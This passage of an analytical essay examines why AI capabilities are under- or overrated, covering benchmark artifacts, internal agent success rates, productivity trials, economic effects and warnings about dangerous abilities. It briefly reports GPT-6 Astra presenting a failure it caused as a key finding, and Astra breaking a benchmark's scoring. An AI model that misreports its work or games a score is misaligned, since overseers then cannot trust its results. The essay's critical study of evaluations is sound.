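The amount of computing a tester allows can greatly change a score. When OpenAI's o3 took the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, it scored 75.7% with limited computing and 87.5% with about 172 times as much, which cut its errors by about half. Prompts and tools also affect scores. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues reported a score of 95% on a set of high-school hacking problems, up from the 29% earlier researchers had reported. They used ordinary prompts, standard tools and several attempts per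 problem. Some of the gain came from different models and repeated attempts rather than better prompting.

AI systems can make the same mistake when they test other models. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment, and it set the models' output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. At that failure rate, a model that is right in 90% of the runs it finishes would score about 70%.

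Wrong answer keys also lower scores. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and confirmed that Astra's answers were right. Rechecking only the apparent failures would miss any error that appeared in both the key and the model's answer.

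Faulty answer keys distort results more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong. If a model truly fails 30% of the problems, only about a tenth of its answers marked wrong will be right. If it truly fails 2%, about 70% of them will be. A benchmark can therefore seem to show a persistent weakness in a model when most of the remaining errors are in the key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts regraded answers to leading physics benchmarks, found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum. Chandra and colleagues noticed that models did better on their own problems than on some other physics benchmarks, even though their problems seemed more advanced.

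Two other results from the physics test show how misleading a single run can be. With web access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem because it kept reaching its output limit, but it solved that problem without access. Astra solved 46 problems without web access and 49 with it. All three differences favoured web access, which would happen by chance one time in eight if access had no effect. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition, so they treat gaps of this size as within the margin of error.

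Time horizons can also come out too low because METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded at a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Scores that are too high

The best-known cause of inflated scores is contamination, in which a model sees the test questions or their answers during training. Researchers can measure it by writing new questions of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), with more than 1,000 new problems modelled on a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which showed that contamination was real. The leading models showed little or no drop, so contamination did not explain their high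 scores.

A model's reliance on memory doesn't always make a test flawed. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems, yet models solved many of them without looking up the formulas they needed, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. We would consider a physicist who knew that much well read. However, some of the experts had used AI tools while solving the problems, so the researchers could not rule out that some answers had leaked.

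SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, had flaws that could understate or overstate their ability. In February 2026 OpenAI reported auditing the 27.6% of problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug properly might score only about 84%. But OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, which could help them pass even a flawed test. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained why the best score of 2025 (81%) fell short of the AI Digest forecast, but the audit makes that explanation more plausible.

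Automatic grading can also accept work that people would reject. In March 2026 METR published a trial in which four software project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected the original human fixes, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. The AI systems could not revise their work after review, as a human programmer would, so the trial measured only first submissions. Models can also exploit flaws in the scoring. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

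Partial credit can make a model's work look more usable than it is. When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, the best models met 65% of the requirements, but staff would have rejected or revised every one of those submissions if a colleague had sent it. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones essential to making the work usable. For example, they proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

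Developers can also raise a score by reporting only their best runs. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. The higher figure is a fair measure of capability when someone can easily tell which attempt worked, as with a proof that a computer can check. When nobody can, a user who receives one of the five answers still has only a 30% chance of getting a good one. Checking can also take time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that, a day after publishing a set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, OpenAI revised 14 of the manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument.

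### OpenAI's records of its own agents

An AI company's own records avoid some of these problems because they cover work that somebody wanted done. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The last two rows of this table show those estimates converted into time horizons with METR's formula. The conversion assumes that every task in a group has the same length, the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

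| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents completed many more of the long tasks in October, but shortening a task raised their odds of success by less than it had in March. This suggests that many of the remaining failures had causes other than length. An agent may fail even a ten-minute task because it lacks a file, misreads a vague request or doesn't know how the team likes things done. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% ones because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes.

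According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The estimated success rates overstate agents' improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and understate it if they responded to better agents by assigning harder work of the same length.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite these failure rates. In October, the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas OpenAI had sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but said its coding agent had helped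 produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Naam's case that benchmarks exaggerate

Naam uses these records in what may be the strongest case that people overrate AI. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, so benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work messy. Forecasters extend benchmark trends and predict that AI will soon do projects that take people months or years. If the companies' own agents are reliable only on tasks of a few minutes, these forecasts start from far too high a figure. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply, and the table above fits that claim.

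Each of Naam's ratios is a benchmark horizon divided by an internal one, both at 80% success. METR had not measured the newest models reliably, so the benchmark horizon is an estimate based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster can fit a line to models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, then use it to estimate a newer model's horizon from its index score. Naam's estimate for the best model on September 1 was 26.7 hours. His ratios were 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 12-minute figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

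The better-known ratios of 33 and 41 come from estimates for the models that the companies' staff were using, not for the best model available. If Naam used the same internal horizons in both comparisons, those models had benchmark horizons of six to seven hours. This comparison is fairer because it does not attribute a difference between two models to the benchmark.

The larger ratios also depend on Naam's September estimate of the 80% success horizon, which looks too high. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a longest horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, almost the same as Naam's figure for 80%. An 80% horizon is usually four to eight times shorter than a 50% one, so METR's measurement suggests an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours. That is still 17 to 34 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the ratio of 33 is plausible but the ratio of 133 is not.

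Both kinds of task are largely software and AI research, with difficulty measured in human working time and success requiring that the AI finish without help. But METR times contractors who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may describe researchers who already know it. When Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the people who maintained the code, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. If OpenAI's estimates do describe experienced researchers, a task that takes them 12 minutes could take a newcomer between one and 3.6 hours, and the ratio of 33 would shrink to between two and seven. Kwa and colleagues made that comparison on only a few tasks, so the correction is very approximate, but it could account for most of the gap.

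Critics of Naam also suggested that some of the tasks assigned to agents may have been impossible. A benchmark designer removes such tasks, but a researcher may not know that an idea can't work until someone tries it. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible as assigned, the agents' October success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 44%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. The comparison with METR also depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of 2.2 hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

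METR accepts part of Naam's argument. It had warned that its horizons do not describe whole jobs. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on them. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

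Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much work a company can give AI without checking the results. The exact ratio is much less certain, because it changes several-fold depending on assumptions that the companies' published figures can't confirm or rule out.

### Developers who felt faster

A randomised trial by METR gives reason to doubt people's judgments about whether AI helps them at work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, popular projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

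The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%, so in this case informed observers overrated AI by a wide margin.

The result does not show that the models could not program. These programmers knew their projects unusually well and had high standards, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If a task takes a person *T* hours, the AI succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing it and checking its work take *c* hours, then delegating saves on average

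*pT* − *c*

hours, assuming that the person has to start again after a failure. For a three-hour task and OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, delegating saves time only if instructions and checking take less than about 83 minutes. At the 25% success rate that OpenAI reported for inference code, the limit is 45 minutes. A capable model can therefore slow down an expert who works quickly and has to check everything.

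METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Among 47 new recruits, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero. But many programmers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true saving was likely larger than it had measured.

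By late 2026, METR was measuring progress at a whole company instead. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This estimate does not depend on how fast people felt they were working, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, including those of OpenAI's researchers.

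### Capability and the economy

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low, while most forecasts of little change in GDP or employment have been right. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains this by separating three stages: inventing new AI methods, which improves capabilities; developing products that use them; and getting people and businesses to adopt those products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Electricity and the internet transformed the economy only after firms had spent years learning to use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI's test scores and still be right to expect little economic change.

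The distinction fits the record on GDP and employment, but so do two other explanations. One is that little change in national output was easy to predict, whatever AI could do. The other is that benchmarks exaggerate usefulness, as Naam argues. If so, output and employment may have changed little because AI can't yet do most of the work, not because firms are slow to adopt it.

If slow adoption protected forecasters from error, they should have predicted AI companies' revenue well, but the AI Digest group's median revenue forecast for 2025 was only about half the actual figure. Customers adopted AI faster than those forecasters expected. Still, these sales are too small to show up clearly in national output. Even the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed by July 2026 is only about a third of one percent of American GDP, and some of their customers are outside the United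 States. A revenue forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of two with almost no effect on the accuracy of a GDP forecast.

Researchers can separate slow adoption from limited ability by looking at places where people are eager to use AI and have the best models. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, agents there should already do most of the work they are given. At OpenAI, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and at Epoch AI, they produced nothing in the main trial that staff would have accepted unchanged. So slow adoption cannot be the whole explanation, though it probably matters more in ordinary firms, where most people have never used the strongest agents.

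The two explanations also imply different timing for the economic effects. If firms are slow to adopt abilities that AI already has, the effects should build up gradually and would continue for years even if models stopped improving. If models fall just short of acceptable work, the effects could come quickly once their work is good enough. In a small example of this, Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts from its trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

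## What late recognition does to warnings of danger

Underrating AI matters most when the underrated ability is dangerous, because safeguards, laws and software repairs take time to put in place. If an ability doubles every *D* months and people recognise it *L* months late, they are wrong about its present level by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

METR's latest estimate is that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, people three months behind underestimate it by a factor of 1.8, and people a year behind by a factor of ten.

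Late recognition also leaves less time to prepare. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous once AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and precautions take 18 months to build. If this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from 5 hours to 160 in 18 months, so work has to begin when it is 5 hours. Officials who are a year behind will think it is 5 hours when it is about 50, and will have only six months left. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, as in METR's oldest trend, the same growth would take 32 months, and officials a year behind would still have 20 months, which is enough. Real dangers have no such exact starting point, but faster progress can still turn a fairly harmless delay into one that ruins a plan.

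Underrating can also stop people from acting at all. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *H*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above *C*/*H*. For a loss eight times the cost, that threshold is 12.5%. The XPT's experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI results that occurred, so they would have taken such a precaution, while the superforecasters, at 9.7%, would not have. Those forecasts were about benchmark scores, which nobody's safety depended on, but forecasts of a dangerous ability would lead to the same choice. Both groups would act if the loss were 100 times the cost (a 1% threshold), and neither would if it were only twice the cost (a 50% threshold). An error in a forecast therefore changes the decision only when it moves the forecast across the threshold.

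### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Biology has one of the clearest cases of a warning sign that came earlier than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025.

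By the experts' own reasoning, their 0.3% estimate was therefore out of date almost as soon as they gave it. Such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The experts also thought that precautions would work well. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models' restrictions harder to get around and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but they seem less urgent to someone who thinks the ability is five years away.

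A high score on a virology test does not mean that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict what share of each group would complete all three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four). With so few successes, the trial cannot exclude a modest benefit from AI, but it excludes a completion rate close to 27%.

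In this case, forecasters overrated AI. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of novices with AI would succeed. Superforecasters were closest, at 16%, although they had been the worst at predicting AI benchmarks in the XPT. The groups of forecasters were too small to rank reliably. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If models improve at laboratory help as fast as they have on tests, those forecasts could be too low.

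The same forecasters had put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and most changed their estimates little or not at all when they saw the results. They gave the 0.3% figure after o3 had done well on the virology test, which the earlier panel had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members and defined an outbreak slightly differently, but it suggests that people may revise their estimates less after a test result than they predict they will. The forecasters may have been right to treat the test as weak evidence, since the laboratory trial supports that view.

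Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a 60% chance for cybersecurity, and a 65% chance for models' ability to act autonomously. Epoch AI reports that all three ratings rose in 2025. The forecasts leaned low, but three results are too few to show a bias. If the probabilities were right and the ratings were independent, all three would still rise about 12% of the time.

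The respondents made the opposite error about public concern, expecting it to grow much faster than it did. A few thought job losses and safety fears would lead more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share rose only from roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. Anyone who relies on public alarm to bring about precautions may therefore wait longer than they expect.

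### The argument that no alarm will sound

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would ever persuade everyone that very advanced AI was close. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, but someone responded in only three of eight groups of three. If three students each decided independently, at least one would respond 98% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to appear calm to avoid looking frightened, and took the others' calm as reassurance. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

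Yudkowsky expects evidence about AI to remain debatable, just as smoke may or may not mean fire. When a machine does something impressive, people learn about the task as well as the machine. The first impressive feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so it will often be reasonable to say that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess. Leading researchers had also described what would convince them that human-level AI was near, but their conditions, such as knowing how to build it with their current tools or no longer finding their own work difficult, would be met only at the very end of its development.

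Even people who are about to succeed can misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky chose such examples because the predictions were wrong, and concedes that other people who said "decades" were right, but he argues that both situations felt the same to the people in them. He suggests that anyone who feels too uncertain to act should imagine that everybody shared their estimate and agreed it was right to act on it. If they would then feel ready, embarrassment is holding them back more than uncertainty.

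Katja Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, replied that even fires seldom have an alarm of this kind. People often ignore fire alarms, and in a filmed version of the experiment a group stayed seated even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger by talking to each other. Someone asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another person goes to look, and each person who leaves makes leaving less embarrassing for the next. Concern about AI could grow this way without an agreed alarm, though more slowly than it should. Grace also doubts the experiment proves a bias, because the smoke was harmless and the groups that ignored it were right.

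Both writers accept that social pressure can delay a response to danger, but they disagree mainly about whether people can overcome it in time. The record so far partly supports Grace. De Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters as results accumulated, and LEAP's panelists slightly raised their estimates of AI's effect on society, without any single event that everyone accepted as decisive. But gradual revision may be too slow for an ability that grows tenfold in a year, which is the situation Yudkowsky fears. *Warning shots*, an essay on AI risk, adds a difficulty unrelated to embarrassment. When models improve every month, a casual reader of headlines sees only steady progress, just as a spectator beside a racetrack can't tell 150 miles an hour from 400.

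### How underrating weakens a warning

The causes of underrating weaken warnings in different ways. A forecaster who underestimates the pace of progress may accept that an ability would be dangerous but think it is too far off to need attention this year. Someone who changes standards may decide, after a model passes a safety test, that the test never measured danger. A listener may reject a warning because it is frightening, or distrust it because the people who know an unreleased model best usually work for the company that will sell it.

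Dangerous abilities are especially hard to judge from exposure to weak models. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and sometimes hold back their strongest models, so someone who tries the public version will get a refusal or a clumsy answer, whatever the company's best model can do. Testers can also miss a danger if they give a model too little computing time or poor tools, and their report will then reassure everyone who relies on it.

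An AI system's frequent failures are a poor reason to dismiss a warning about its misuse. An employer needs a system that is nearly always right, but an attacker can often try again. If a system succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Unreliability therefore protects people from attackers much less than it protects office workers from replacement, unless a failed attempt alerts somebody.

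False alarms weaken later warnings too. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had waited nine months to study the full model, and some critics thought the company had been seeking publicity.

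Suppose a listener gives some danger a 10% chance, will act if the chance exceeds 12.5%, and believes that a warning from an AI company triples the odds. A warning then raises the listener's estimate to 25%, which is well above the threshold. If the listener has learned from past false alarms that the company's warnings raise the odds by only a fifth, the estimate rises to just under 12% and the listener does nothing.

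But a warning can be justified even if no harm follows. Someone who takes precautions against many dangers, each with a 12.5% chance of occurring, will find that about seven in eight never occur. They still break even if each danger would do eight times as much harm as the precaution against it. Delaying a text generator for nine months did fairly little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. A precaution that shut down a hospital's computers would need much stronger evidence.

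### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to secure their software. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model and it was unclear how much humans had helped. Marcus adds that AI can cause harm without being generally intelligent. Some critics also accused the podcast host Rob Wiblin of being too alarmist about the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that they were right at 50%.

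The British government's AI Security Institute did test the model independently. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its results were still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so a test with a lower limit would have understated its ability. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

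Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) reviewed all the public evidence its researchers could find, treating finding software flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one scale. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five).

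Part of the disagreement came from people judging different systems. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos that was about equally capable, not with the stronger version Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Several of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid a difference that newer, harder benchmarks revealed.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's programme offered partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more flaws simply because they were searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, found only one minor flaw with Mythos, and their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch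 AI thinks Mythos's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, the April announcement may have exaggerated what was new about Mythos and also come late as a warning about that ability. People who dismissed the announcement because older models could do the same would then have had reason to worry months earlier.

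Epoch AI published its review of the warning nine weeks after the announcement, and by then Anthropic had released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A developer or government can avoid some of these disputes by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says in advance it will act. In December 2023 OpenAI published a framework that graded its models from low to critical in four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ways of causing such harm,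 and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

Such a threshold commits a company to a standard before it knows the result. The threshold applies to the company's strongest models, so it does not depend on what outsiders can see by trying a free product. A few people inside the company can act on it without the public agreement that Yudkowsky considers impossible.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold prompted a warning in 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out having reached the Critical level. It had come to that conclusion only the night before and had rated earlier models as High. If a company treats a danger as real until it can rule it out, uncertainty makes it more cautious. Uncertainty usually has the opposite effect on people who underrate AI.

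Thresholds can't warn of danger if a company removes them. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk in other ways, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society does need to respond to persuasion, but that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

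The change removed a check on OpenAI. It does not look like an attempt to hide a result, because the company's rating for persuasion was only medium at the time. But AI Digest's respondents had given a 40% chance that the rating would rise to high during 2025, and now nobody will know whether it would have. A company can have good reasons for dropping a category, but a threshold gives much less protection if the company can remove it before a model reaches it.

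Competition can also weaken thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic has gone further. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes its earlier policy, which set capability levels, required safeguards for each and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, saying the new version would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the change removed the automatic trigger for a pause, partly because an executive saw little sense in one company binding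 itself while its competitors raced ahead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the old policy with somewhat stronger safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But the policy did not create agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. The laboratory trial shows why agreement is hard. A company that judges by test scores whether a model could help novices would have warned about the models of mid-2025, while a company that waits for an eight-week trial may get its answer after the next model is out. Fixing a threshold in advance prevents people from changing their minds for convenience, but it doesn't improve a poor test. Companies will sometimes need to replace a threshold, preferably before they know the result.

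### Agreement about capability, disagreement about danger

Even people who accept the same test results can disagree about what the results mean. In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. A tripling would mean making as much progress in two years as was made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

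The researchers then asked what participants would think if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median estimate barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. If a precaution is worth taking when the estimate is above 12.5%, that result would change the superforecasters' decision. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. To settle disagreements, evaluators therefore need to look for results that at least one side does not expect.

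The two groups disagreed much more about danger. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of the world's energy use in one year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups' estimates were higher on the assumption that progress had tripled in speed, but the gap did not close. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and participants' estimates on some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger study.

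Even so, underrated capabilities alone can't easily explain a gap this wide. If the superforecasters raised their estimate of faster progress from 8% to 18%, and their estimate of an extreme event rose in proportion, from 0.5% to about 1.1%, the experts' estimate would still be at least 16 times as high. The superforecasters' written explanations suggest another reason for the gap. Many doubted that even very advanced AI would cause such events, because they expected physical and technical barriers to slow it and people to intervene.

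How well someone predicted AI's abilities therefore does not settle whether they are right about its dangers. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks to humanity, including extinction. This was a weak test for AI because few of the short-run questions concerned it. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. For now, the experts' better record on AI benchmarks is little evidence that their estimates of danger, which are higher than the superforecasters', are more accurate.
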